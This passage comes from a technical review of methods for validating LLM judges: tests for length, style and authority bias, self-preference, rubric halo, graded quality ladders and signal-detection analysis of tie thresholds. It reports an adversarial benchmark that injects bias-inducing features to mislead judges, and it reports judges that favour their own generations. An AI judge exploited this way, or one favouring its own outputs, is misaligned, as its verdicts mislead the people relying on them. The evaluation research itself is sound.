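Their result is weak evidence for that advice because the test doesn't hold quality fixed. The longer answer in an ordinary pair may be better or worse for other reasons, and the correlation mixes those reasons with the effect of length. The correlation was also a poor predictor for Llama-3.3-70B, which had one of the lowest values in the study (0.0011) but was right on only 64% of Li and colleagues' pairs when it also had to be right on the padded version.

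The correlations are also suspiciously small. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 by chance, but 18 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. This isn't conclusive, since judges that rate the same pairs share much of the same chance error. The calculation may have recorded length by slot but the verdict by answer, in which case the two orders of each pair would cancel out and any real effect of length would nearly vanish. This is a guess, but the item-level data that Norman and colleagues plan to release could settle it.

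*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) corrects for length with a regression that predicts a judge's preference from the models, the question and the difference in length. The paper then estimates how often each model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This method works on answers of any length, but if a model's answers are longer because they include more useful detail, the correction may remove credit that the model deserves.

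The alternative is to match the lengths in advance, as Usami and colleagues did for the answers on their quality ladder. Matching lengths still leaves differences in tone, layout and vocabulary. It is also mainly useful for test sets, because in use a judge compares answers of whatever length the models produce.

### Style, format and authority cues

Style is harder to vary than length because a rewrite can change the meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that generates altered answers, checks them and runs the judge on them. One of its tests changes only the formatting, and another paraphrases the answer while keeping its facts. The judge should give the same score in both cases. The formatting test separates style from meaning more cleanly, because a program can remove bullet points or blank lines without changing any words. But some formatting carries meaning.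 Numbered steps show the order of actions, and in some programming languages the indentation determines what the code does.

To test a broader change in style, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their pairs in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping the facts the same and the length within 20%. Each of the seven judges was right on both versions in 82.8% to 96.0% of pairs, so the change in tone affected most of them far less than padding did.

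Two features of the design make this result less reassuring. Li and colleagues say they padded only one answer, but they don't say the same of the polishing, and in a parallel procedure for JudgeBench they polished both answers. If both answers become more formal, the test shows whether a formal tone disrupts the judge's decisions, but not whether the judge prefers a formal answer to a plain one. Position may also have inflated the scores. Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.0% on the style test, compared with about 92% on the plain pairs averaged over both orders. That is possible only if the style test used an order that suited the judge. The test set lists the correct answer first by default, so a judge that favours the first slot would have had an advantage.

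JudgeBench-Pro is an adversarial version of JudgeBench that uses an automated method to inject features known to bias judges. On knowledge questions, accuracy averaged over both answer orders fell from 73.1% on the original benchmark to 29.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 60.7% to 22.9% for GPT-4o. Position bias can't explain scores this low, because a judge that always picked the same slot would be right in exactly half of the calls. A judge scoring below 50% must be choosing the wrong answer in both orders on many pairs, so swapping the order would not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the seven judges, at 67.1%. Because the pairs were designed to mislead judges, these rates show what an adversary could achieve, not how often ordinary answers mislead a judge.

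An authority cue is a sign of expertise, such as a citation or the name of an institution. A tester can hold quality fixed by attributing the same claim to a professor in one version of an answer and to nobody in the other. Citations are harder to test because adding one can change the answer's quality. A real citation may improve the answer because the reader can check it, while an invented one makes it worse.

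Li and colleagues' results involve authority but don't isolate its effect. The polished versions combined an authoritative tone with other changes in wording, and the fabricated facts mixed invented references with invented statistics, mechanisms and entities. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct answer in only 67% of comparisons where the wrong answer contained a fabrication, compared with 95% where it omitted a condition. The invented references may have biased its choices, or it may have failed to detect which facts were false.

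### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. It raises the scores of some models and not others, so unlike general harshness it can change a ranking. A good test needs answers that are equally good by an independent standard, and at least two judges that assess both their own work and each other's. Without that standard, a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng with the finding in its title, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

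GPT-4o had written all the wrong answers in Li and colleagues' test set, so they checked whether this gave it an advantage as a judge. It came sixth out of seven in overall accuracy, and they concluded that it had no systematic advantage. This conclusion is reasonable, but the low ranking isn't evidence against self-preference, because a judge that favoured GPT-4o's writing would choose GPT-4o's wrong answers more often and score lower. For the 1,196 pairs from multiple-choice exams, GPT-4o had also expanded the correct answer, so any preference for its own prose would have applied to both answers.

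In another of their experiments, which is more informative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new wrong answers for 200 of the pairs, while the correct answers stayed the same. On fabricated facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 22 points, the smallest drop of any judge, and GPT-4o's fell by 38. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges favoured their own writing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 now faced its own wrong answers and GPT-4o no longer did. However, the new answers were harder for every judge, and the strongest judge would probably have lost the least anyway, so a modest self-preference could still be present.

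In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each judge's explanation identified the planted error, and a human annotator reviewed 120 of its decisions. Of the 26 explanations by Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 13 and the human accepted 19, so it was stricter with its own family than the human was. But the sample contained every explanation that Sonnet 4.6 had rejected and only a small fraction of those it had accepted. Favouritism would mostly consist of accepting bad explanations, and the sample included only 13 accepted Claude explanations, so the review had little chance of detecting it.

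### Halo between rubric criteria

The halo effect, in which a judge's general impression affects its marks for separate criteria, is a form of cross-sensitivity within the rubric. It is difficult to measure because essays that are good in one way tend to be good in others, so even a perfect judge would give correlated marks.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo by fitting a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Subtracting the prediction from the actual mark leaves a residual. If essays that score higher than predicted on one criterion also tend to do so on the others, the residuals are correlated, and halo is the average of these correlations. Across 12 LLM judges that marked Portuguese essays on five criteria, it averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

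Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered a comparison with trained human raters, which required the judges' halo to exceed the human figure by more than 0.10. The human marks came from two sets of English essays, with halo of 0.00 to 0.07 in one set and 0.26 in the other, and a pooled figure of 0.148. The judges exceeded the pooled figure by 0.116, narrowly meeting the requirement. However, the judges and the human raters had marked different essays in different languages with different rubrics, so the result does not clearly show that judges have more halo than people.

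The earlier result reversed in a later check, where 11 of the judges marked the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters and one statistical model covered all the marks. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second set, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set.

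Surprisingly, the same human raters' marks showed halo of at most 0.26 when the model covered only humans, but at least 0.36 when it included the judges. One likely reason is that the 11 judges outnumber the two humans, so the joint model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' marks. If a human rater rates an essay higher overall than the judges do, that rater's marks for it will all exceed the model's predictions together, which looks like halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and acknowledges deciding on the second check only after seeing the first result.

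The practical remedy is to mark each criterion in a separate call. When Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges, halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The experiment was exploratory, but a reduction of that size is useful to anyone who reports marks by criterion.

Some of the reduction may come from random sampling rather than better judgement. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, and when one reply contains all five marks, the same random variation can raise or lower them together. Separate calls vary independently. Lower correlation also doesn't prove that the individual marks are more accurate; that would require comparing them with human marks on each criterion. Separate calls don't remove halo completely, because the judge still reads the whole essay in each one. They also multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria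 and create a new judge configuration, whose severity may differ from that of the old one.

### When cross-sensitivity is an error

Most of these tests count a judge's sensitivity to style as a fault, but readers care about how an answer is written. If two answers contain the same facts and one is easier to follow, many people would call it better, and a judge that agrees with them is judging correctly. Usami and colleagues accept this point, and treat differences in surface form as irrelevant only because their task defines quality as the number of checklist items an answer covers.

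Human preference labels also include any effect of style. People who voted on MT-Bench answers saw the original wording and layout. Li and colleagues did not restyle those answers because a rewrite might change which one people would have preferred.

As with answer length, whether a preference for style is an error depends on the rubric, so the rubric's author has to state whether style counts. Under a checklist rubric, all 27 of Qwen2.5-14B's stable preferences are false. If the rubric also rewards clarity, some of them may be correct, but only if someone has established which answers are clearer. A team can't decide after seeing the results that it wanted the judge to prefer longer or more polished answers.

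Judges can follow an instruction to disregard superficial differences. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, telling it to return a tie if the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, verbosity or surface form. The model's raw false preference on the 60 equal pairs fell from 0.258 to zero, but it also began to miss some small but real differences.

The objection doesn't apply to order or authorship, because no sensible rubric gives an answer credit for appearing first or for having been written by the judge. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how much length and style count. If style may only break ties between equally accurate answers, a judge may choose the clearer of two answers that cover the same checklist items, but it should never choose a padded answer with a planted error over a correct one. A tester can check both cases. Li and colleagues deliberately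 left their criteria vague to avoid imposing their own view of what judges should value, so their figures show how judges treat length and style by default, not how well they follow a rubric that specifies how much each counts.

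## Graded quality ladders and the smallest difference a judge detects

A judge that always declares a tie would pass every null test, so the code study included faulty programs as a positive control. Such a control consists of pairs with a known difference that a working judge has to find. One easy pair isn't enough, because a judge that notices an empty answer may still overlook a missing detail. A quality ladder includes differences of several sizes, so the tester can look for the smallest one the judge reliably detects.

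### Building a ladder from a checklist

The checklists in the controlled study by Usami and colleagues had five requirements per task. As an invented example, suppose a library has to announce a closure. The notice must give the dates, the reason, a place to return books, the new due date for loans and a phone number. A tester builds the ladder as follows:

1. Put the five requirements in a fixed order.
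2. Write a notice that meets none of them. This is level 0.
3. Write level 1 to meet the first requirement, level 2 to meet the first two, and so on up to level 5, which meets all five.
4. Bring all six notices to about the same length, so that the judge can't find the better one by its size.
5. Pair each level with every other level, and show each pair in both orders.

Each task yields five pairs one step apart, four pairs two steps apart, and so on down to a single pair five steps apart. The study's 10 tasks therefore gave 150 pairs, and each judge was called 300 times.

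The levels are nested so that nobody has to weigh one requirement against another. If one notice gave the dates and another gave the reason and the phone number, the second would meet more requirements, but most readers would prefer the first. On a nested ladder, the higher answer meets every requirement the lower one meets and at least one more, so it is better under any weighting that gives each requirement some value. Nesting fixes the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Losing the dates does more harm than losing the phone number, yet both count as a gap of 1.

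Matching answers for length can introduce a new difference. A notice that meets one requirement needs filler to be as long as one that meets five, and a judge might react to the filler instead of the missing information. In the study, the lengths also differed slightly at the widest quality gap, where the better answer was four words shorter in all 10 tasks. A preference for long answers therefore can't explain correct choices at that gap, although a preference for short ones could in principle.

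### Target sensitivity and the detection threshold

As a formula, target sensitivity at gap δ is

P(δ) = (calls at gap δ that pick the better answer) / (all calls at gap δ, including ties).

The detection threshold is the smallest gap δ at which P(δ) reaches 0.75. Usami and colleagues read it from a curve fitted so that it never falls as the gap grows, which removes small reversals due to chance.

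The 75% level is harder to reach for a judge that declares ties than for one that always picks a winner. A judge that never ties can reach it by identifying the better answer in half the pairs and guessing in the rest, since half its guesses will be right on average. A judge that declares a tie instead of guessing gains nothing from chance, so it has to identify the better answer in three quarters of the pairs.

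| Judge | Gap 1, 100 calls: right / tie / wrong | Gap 5, 20 calls: right | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 / 0 / 39 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 20 | at most 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 / 6 / 0 | 20 | at most 1 |

Llama-3.1-8B's target sensitivity of 0.61 at gap 1 overstates how often it detected a single missing requirement. The judge chose by position on nearly all the equally good pairs. If it also did so whenever it missed a real difference, each missed pair would give one right call and one wrong call across the two orders. The 61 right calls out of 100 would then come from 11 pairs judged correctly in both orders and 39 decided by position, so the judge would have detected the missing requirement about a fifth of the time. It reached the 75% level only when the worse answer lacked four more of the five requirements than the better one, although the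 interval for that threshold runs from 2.7 to 4.

The two Qwen judges are harder to rank. Qwen2.5-14B has the higher target sensitivity at gap 1 (1.00 against 0.94), but all six of Qwen2.5-32B's misses were ties rather than choices of the worse answer. Qwen2.5-14B hardly ever calls a tie, even when two answers are equally good, so it was unlikely to miss this way. The difference in sensitivity may therefore reflect how readily each judge calls a tie rather than how well it tells the answers apart.

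The two judges can't be ranked by their thresholds either. Both were already above 75% at the smallest gap on the ladder, one requirement, so each threshold could be anywhere below that. Statisticians call such a result left-censored. A finer ladder would need half-steps, such as a notice that gives the month of the closure but not the dates.

The perfect scores at gap 5 come from only 20 calls on 10 pairs, and the 95% interval extends down to 0.84 even if the calls are treated as independent. The comparison is also very easy, since one answer meets every requirement and the other meets none.

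### Whether scores fall in step with severity

Checklists suit tasks whose requirements can be listed separately. For other tasks, researchers usually start with a good sample and damage it by increasing amounts. The judge's scores should then fall at each step.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) weakened an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks with simulated customers, using 12 configurations that they expected to be good, medium or degraded. The configurations had the same prompt and tools and differed only in settings such as temperature, maximum reply length and maximum number of steps. Each produced 60 conversations. A largely automatic check recorded whether the agent completed each task, an LLM judge scored the service from 1 to 7, and three people rated their satisfaction with a sample of the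 conversations. The table's figures for the good and medium tiers are averages over the configurations in each tier.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | LLM judge | Human satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tier (3 configurations) | 66% | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Medium tier (5 configurations) | 64% | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| Replies cut at 96 tokens | 20% | 2.27 | 2.94 |
| Replies cut at 72 tokens, 12 steps allowed | 2% | 2.38 | 3.12 |
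| 6 steps allowed | 0% | 2.70 | 4.64 |
| Replies cut at 48 tokens, high temperature, stop at first error | 0% | 1.65 | 2.69 |

The judge scored all four degraded configurations below the other eight, so it passed as a coarse detector, but it didn't order the four correctly. It gave the highest score among them to the agent limited to six steps, which completed no tasks, and ranked the agent that completed a fifth of its tasks third. Scores also barely differed between the good and medium tiers, but this doesn't show a fault in the judge, because the share of completed tasks barely differed either.

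Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) graded software faults at three levels of severity in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*. They took 456 Java methods (short units of program code) with their documentation and altered the documentation, the code or both. A heavy fault is an explicit contradiction, a normal fault appears only with certain inputs, and a subtle fault affects a corner case. Seven models then scored the quality of the material from 0 to 1 without being told what had changed.

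Average scores followed the order of severity for both kinds of fault, but the differences between grades were much smaller for code. Depending on the model, material with subtle documentation faults scored 0.152 to 0.253 higher than material with heavy ones, compared with 0.049 to 0.123 for code faults. One explanation is that a reader can spot a contradiction in prose directly but has to work out what code does to find a fault in it. The grades may also differ in size, because nothing ensures that a heavy documentation fault is as bad as a heavy code fault. Each grade used a different set of 152 methods, so these differences between group averages don't show how much any one method's score fell.

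In *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), Fandina, Farchi and colleagues at IBM tested whether judges score the outputs for each item in the right order. They built three-level ladders for three tasks involving COBOL, an old programming language that many businesses still use, and tested 12 judge configurations (six models with two prompts each). The alignment score is the share of pairs in which the better output gets a higher score. Equal scores count as failures because otherwise a judge could reach 100% by giving every output the same score, which is the single-answer version of the always-tie problem.

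A special decoder, the part of a system that picks each next word, produced two ladders of COBOL program summaries. It copied the first part of a good summary and then favoured less likely words, which made the text vaguer and introduced mistakes. For the first ladder, it copied 70% of the good summary for the middle level and 40% for the lowest. For the second, it copied 80% and 60%, so the levels differed less. The three judge configurations that did best on the first ladder all had lower alignment on the second, as expected if the smaller differences were close to the limit of what they could detect.

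Fandina and colleagues then rewrote the prompts using the judges' mistakes, and two of the three configurations improved. They measured the improvement on the same finer ladder, so part of it may come from fitting the prompts to those examples. The alignment score depends only on whether a judge's marks fall, not on how far. A judge that gives marks of 7, 6 and 5 gets the same alignment score as one that gives 7, 6 and 1, even if one set of marks reflects the damage better.

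*BabelJudge* uses a program to damage answers in five ways, such as dropping sentences from the end, shuffling sentences or altering numbers, each at two strengths, 0.3 and 0.6. The only judge tested, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, preferred the undamaged answer in 81.5% of its choices in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. These figures combine both strengths, so they can't show whether the judge noticed stronger damage more often. They also leave out ties, which makes them higher than target sensitivity. Each language had only 10 original answers. The Swahili result still suggests a weakness, but the order of the other three languages could easily be chance.

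A tester can create as many quality steps as needed by varying the rate of random noise. But equal increases in noise don't necessarily cause equal losses in quality. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment with random character edits, nearly all of the fall in the average mark came between edit rates of 30% and 50%. Those marks may be correct if that is the range where the meaning is lost. Without an independent measure of how much meaning survives, a tester can't separate the judge's behaviour from the effect of the noise.

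### Whether each step really lowers quality

If a step doesn't lower quality, a judge that finds no difference is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. The nested checklist gives the strongest guarantee that each step lowers quality, because each lower answer lacks something the rubric requires. The guarantee covers only the checklist, and Usami and colleagues don't claim that counting requirements captures the quality of natural answers.

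Adding faults to correct work is almost as secure if someone checks the faults. Ulfat and colleagues required altered code to compile, inspected every variant by hand and had two annotators label the severity. Fandina and colleagues left more to the model that added the faults. For their code-generation task, they told it to insert two errors to make the middle level, and then to change half the names in the program to make the lowest. If the model changed each name everywhere it appeared, the second step would not affect what the program does.

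The language-independent changes in *BabelJudge* can also fail on particular answers. Altering the numbers has no effect on an answer without numbers. Another change removes capitalised or entity-like words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so it may remove fewer words in those languages. When a change leaves the answer intact, the correct verdict is a tie, so the benchmark's label is wrong.

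Using weaker models or worse settings is the least reliable way to build a quality ladder, because they lower quality only on average, and a small model sometimes beats a large one on a particular item. In the GAUGE experiment, higher temperatures and mild limits were supposed to produce a medium tier, but the share of completed tasks fell only from 66% to 64%. With 60 conversations per configuration, that difference could easily be due to chance. Bodhwani and colleagues checked success independently, so readers can see that the ladder lacks this step.

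Fandina and colleagues had no such check and used other LLM judges to remove doubtful items. These judges scored each output from 0 to 100 in two directions, for instance assessing the summary against the program and then the program against the summary. An item was kept only if its average score never rose when quality dropped from one level to a worse one.

| Task | How they lowered quality | Items built | Items kept |
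|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, first ladder | Special decoder | 285 | 147 |
| Summaries, finer ladder | Special decoder | 285 | 138 |
| COBOL to Java | Smaller models | 241 | 174 |
| Instructions to COBOL | Injected errors | 300 | 234 |

For summaries, the filter removed about half of the items. Some of these may not have lost any quality, while others may have lost too little for the filtering judges to detect. Removing items with small but real losses makes the test easier than the task it represents.

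The filter also makes the test partly circular, because the two models used to filter summaries, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium, were also among the six under test. They supplied two of the three configurations that reached the second round. They may be the best judges of COBOL summaries, but they also had an advantage, because the filter kept only items they had already scored in the expected order. The different prompts reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Human labels on a few dozen of the rejected items would show how many the filter had wrongly discarded.

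### Whether people see the same steps

The people whose opinion a judge is meant to predict can miss a real difference in quality between tiers. In the GAUGE table, human raters gave the medium tier a higher average satisfaction rating than the good tier. They gave 4.64, the second-highest rating of any configuration, to the agent that ran out of steps and never completed a task. Its conversations stopped partway through, but each turn up to that point read as helpful.

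The raters agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were rating satisfaction, while the ladder was based on task completion. A judge that scored the six-step agent highest of the four degraded configurations would therefore look right when validated against these ratings and wrong when validated against task success. The panel rated only 150 conversations, so the smaller differences between configurations are uncertain.

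The severity labels for Java faults partly measure how easy a fault is to notice, because Ulfat and colleagues defined a subtle fault as one that takes close comparison to find. It is therefore unsurprising that models penalise heavy faults more. A programmer might instead grade the same faults by the damage they cause, and rank a rare fault that corrupts data above an obvious one that any test would catch. The two annotators could confirm that a fault fitted its definition, but that doesn't show that heavy faults are worse for users.

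### From ladders to natural answers

The available comparisons suggest that judges do worse on natural answers than on synthetic ones. Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer in 94% of calls at the ladder's smallest gap, but in only 82.4% of comparisons on RewardBench 2 under a neutral rubric. Newer judges in the same paper by Usami and colleagues found the faulty program in 95% to 100% of comparisons, and on the benchmark they chose the answer labelled as better in 87% to 91%. But the prompts and tasks differed, some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, and nobody knows how many checklist steps separate two natural answers. A high score on a ladder should therefore be treated as a minimum requirement. A judge that fails to notice when an answer omits one requirement from a short list will probably miss subtler faults, but noticing the omission is only weak evidence that the judge will succeed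 on other tasks.

A ladder can make the worse of two instruments look better. Bodhwani and colleagues compared their LLM judge with a free signal that records only whether the conversation ran to its end. On the ladder's 12 altered configurations, the signal had a rank correlation of 0.87 with task success, against 0.80 for the judge. On 25 unaltered agents from six providers, the signal's correlation was only 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. The signal did well on the ladder because the deliberate damage mostly cut conversations short, whereas 96.5% of the unaltered agents' failures came from conversations that ended normally.

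The 25 agents also form a natural ladder, with success rates from 28% to 87%. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the less successful agent higher in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. This error rate rose to 31% (95% interval 11.6% to 50%) for pairs less than 10 points apart, and to 45%, close to chance, for pairs within 5 points. These figures are based on each agent's average score over many conversations, so a verdict on a single conversation would be even less reliable.

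Some of those errors may come from the reference ranking. The standard error of each agent's success rate is about 3 to 6 points, so a measured gap of 5 points may have the wrong sign. Bodhwani and colleagues argue that such noise doesn't explain the 31% error rate, because all five scoring signals misordered only four of the 60 close pairs that at least one of them got wrong. But they also report that averaging four judges left the error at 31%, because the judges tended to misorder the same pairs, as they would if the reference were wrong. Running the agents on more tasks would narrow the uncertainty in their success rates and show how many of these pairs the judges actually misordered.

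## How the operating point trades ties against errors

On the quality ladder, Qwen2.5-32B called a tie in six of the 100 comparisons where one answer met one more requirement than the other. It may have failed to detect the missing requirement, or detected it but treated it as too minor to report. The team needs a better judge in the first case but only a different instruction in the second. Signal detection theory can distinguish these cases.

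### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory treats the evidence on each trial as a single number that varies from trial to trial. Trials with a signal and trials without one therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. A correct report is a hit, and a report when there is no signal is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and both curves have the same spread, then

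d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which measures how well the observer can separate them. The value c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint. A positive c means that the observer demands strong evidence.

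Suppose a judge has to report whether the two answers in a pair differ in quality, and they differ in half of the pairs. The table shows one judge, with a d′ of 2, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | 74% |
| Middle | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | +1 | 74% |

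*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the rates in the first two rows for two people taking a memory test for faces. The two differ only in how readily they report having seen a face before, but comparing their percentages correct would make one seem to have a better memory. A judge's accuracy can mislead in the same way. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes nearly all the false alarms and about 40% of the hits, but doesn't change how well the judge can tell the pairs apart.

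The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction that replaces a false-alarm rate of zero in N trials with 0.5/N and treats a perfect hit rate similarly. The corrected d′ depends partly on the number of trials. The June version of the paper by Usami and colleagues gives the same d′ of 3.38 for all three judges at the widest quality gap, and again for one of them under a stricter prompt. Every judge was right in all 20 calls at that gap, so 3.38 is the highest d′ the test can give and can't be used to rank the judges.

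### The strict-tie prompt

The controlled study included a direct attempt to move the threshold. Qwen2.5-32B judged some of the ladder pairs again with the stricter prompt, which told it to ignore superficial differences.

| Comparison | Baseline prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs, 120 calls: winner named | 25.8% | 0% |
| Gap 1, 100 calls: right / tie / wrong | 94 / 6 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
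| Gap 5, 20 calls: right | 20 | 20 |

Under the strict prompt, the judge missed half of the smallest real differences. All 44 of the lost correct choices became ties rather than wrong choices. In the June version, the researchers concluded that prompting moves the threshold without changing the resolution. They withdrew that conclusion in the October revision because they had run the strict prompt at only two of the ladder's five gaps, too few to fit a full curve.

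The original reading was tempting, since the numbers resemble the move from the middle to the strict row of the first table. But a judge that had become worse at seeing small differences would also return more ties. A rough calculation shows how little the data can say about this. Treat the task as reporting whether there is any difference, so that naming a winner is a hit at gap 1 and a false alarm on an equal pair. For the baseline prompt,

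d′ = z(0.94) − z(0.258) = 1.55 + 0.65 = 2.2.

The strict prompt produced no false alarms in 120 calls, so d′ has no finite value without a correction. Wixted's correction gives 2.6, which would mean that the strict prompt improved the judge's resolution. If the true false-alarm rate were 3.1%, the top of the 95% interval that Usami and colleagues report, d′ would be 1.9, which would mean that resolution got worse. The results therefore don't show whether resolution improved, worsened or stayed the same. The gap-5 results don't settle this, because a judge could lose a lot of resolution and still notice that an answer lacks all five requirements.

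Even exact rates at two thresholds might not be enough, because the formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same spread. Some results suggest that language models violate this assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. It treated a correct answer as the signal and the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, this log-probability was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

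If the signal and no-signal curves have unequal spreads, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Suppose the no-signal curve has 0.6 times the standard deviation of the signal curve, and their centres are two no-signal standard deviations apart. The formula gives a d′ of 1.2 with the threshold at the centre of the no-signal curve, and 2.0 with it at the centre of the signal curve. A tester who had only these two results would conclude that the stricter threshold had improved the observer's perception.

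A prompt that encourages caution can also affect more than the threshold. In an exploratory part of the same study, Cacioli gave such a prompt to the two instruction-tuned models. Their thresholds barely moved (c changed by 0.01 to 0.11), but their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale similar to d′, and they refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. These were small models answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result may not apply to judges.

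Changing the temperature shifts both the threshold and sensitivity, although Cacioli's preregistered prediction was that only the threshold would move. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.071 to 0.146. (The ROC curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves, and an area of 0.5 means chance.) The models had not become more knowledgeable. One model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same range, because a higher temperature changes the answers as well as the confidence in them.

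A rubric can also have the side effect of changing whether the parser can read the verdict, which signal detection theory does not cover. Devstral Small 2, the judge that wrapped its verdicts in code blocks, had formatting failures that made 188 of its 306 replies invalid under the neutral rubric, compared with 23 of 306 under the strict one.

### Designs that could separate threshold from resolution

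One suitable design would plot how often the judge names a winner at each gap on a quality ladder. A strict prompt that only raises the threshold would shift this curve towards larger gaps without changing its slope, while one that reduces resolution would flatten it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, uses a similar curve. It plots the rate of "yes" decisions against a graded score for the evidence, and pairs the slope with d′ and the point where the curve crosses from "no" to "yes" with c.

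The existing ladder is too coarse to measure the slope of the baseline curve, even with the strict prompt run at every gap. Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in 26% of calls at gap 0 and 94% at gap 1, so nearly the whole curve lies within one step. Measuring the slope would take several levels between those two gaps and many more than 10 tasks.

Another design asks the judge for a graded verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends this for judges behind an API, whose internal scores are hidden. The judge might rate its preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and the tester then decides how large a rating in either direction counts as naming a winner. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give three operating points from the same replies. If the points for the baseline and strict prompts fall on one curve, the strict prompt has only moved the threshold.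 Some judges use only one or two of the grades, and the paper reports each of these judges as a single point. Asking for grades also creates a new judge configuration, so the curve may not describe the judge a team already runs.

Graded verdicts would also allow fairer comparisons between judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that comparing two judges at their default settings means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. The ladder results therefore can't rank the two Qwen judges. Qwen2.5-14B almost never calls a tie, and its resolution could be better or worse than the other judge's if both had the same false-alarm rate.

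The simplest option is to disallow ties. Wixted notes that an observer who must pick the stronger of two signals has no threshold to set, so the percentage correct becomes a fair measure. After each of the strictly prompted judge's 50 ties at gap 1, a tester could require it to pick an answer. If it picked the better answer nearly every time, it had detected the difference but reported a tie. About 25 correct picks would suggest guessing. Position bias would still affect the picks, so the tester would need to present each pair in both orders.

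### The same trade on benchmark answers

Usami and colleagues then compared neutral and strict rubrics on RewardBench 2, whose answers come from language models rather than a checklist. The main study used 102 tasks, 17 from each of the benchmark's six categories, and shared no items with their earlier experiments. They chose pairs whose answers differed by at most 20 words, and fixed the items, judges, schedule and analysis before making any calls. Each judge compared an answer with an identical copy once per task and rubric, and compared the answer labelled better with the other one in both orders.

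Under each rubric, the upper bound on a judge's false preferences between identical answers had to be no more than 0.05, and the lower bound on its target sensitivity had to be at least 0.75.

The judges, Qwen2.5-32B and the newer Qwen3.6, tied on all 102 identical pairs under both the neutral and strict rubrics, so the strict rubric had no false preferences to remove on those pairs. Under the strict rubric, both judges missed the limit for sensitivity, with lower bounds of 0.539 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.745 for Qwen3.6. Qwen2.5-32B was far below the limit, but Qwen3.6 missed it by half a percentage point and might well pass a larger test.

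In a re-evaluation on the same 102 tasks, gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern. With the neutral rubric it was sensitive enough, but it got two identical pairs wrong, which put the upper bound on its false-preference rate over the limit. With the strict rubric it got none wrong. Qwen3.8, the other judge in the re-evaluation, did not have this problem. The strict rubric thus removed much of Qwen2.5-32B's sensitivity and may have helped gpt-oss-120b slightly, although two false preferences are weak evidence that it needed correcting. The effect of a strict rubric on one judge cannot be predicted from its effect on another.

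The largest benchmark study used 485 tasks and a single locally run judge, which made 2,910 calls. The judge met both limits under both rubrics. But in precise instruction following, where an answer has to obey exact constraints, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%), which is worse than tossing a coin. Ties count as misses here, so the low figure may reflect a high threshold, a failure to check the constraints, or both. The researchers claim only that the judge passed overall, not in each category, so a team that mostly evaluates instruction following can't rely on the overall pass.

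### What a tie costs

Whether a strict rubric is worth its ties depends on what happens after one. Usami and colleagues combine the outcomes in a formula for the expected loss per comparison:

R = π · [λ_F · P(false preference) + λ_I · P(invalid)] + (1 − π) · [λ_W · P(wrong) + λ_T · P(tie) + λ_I · P(invalid)]

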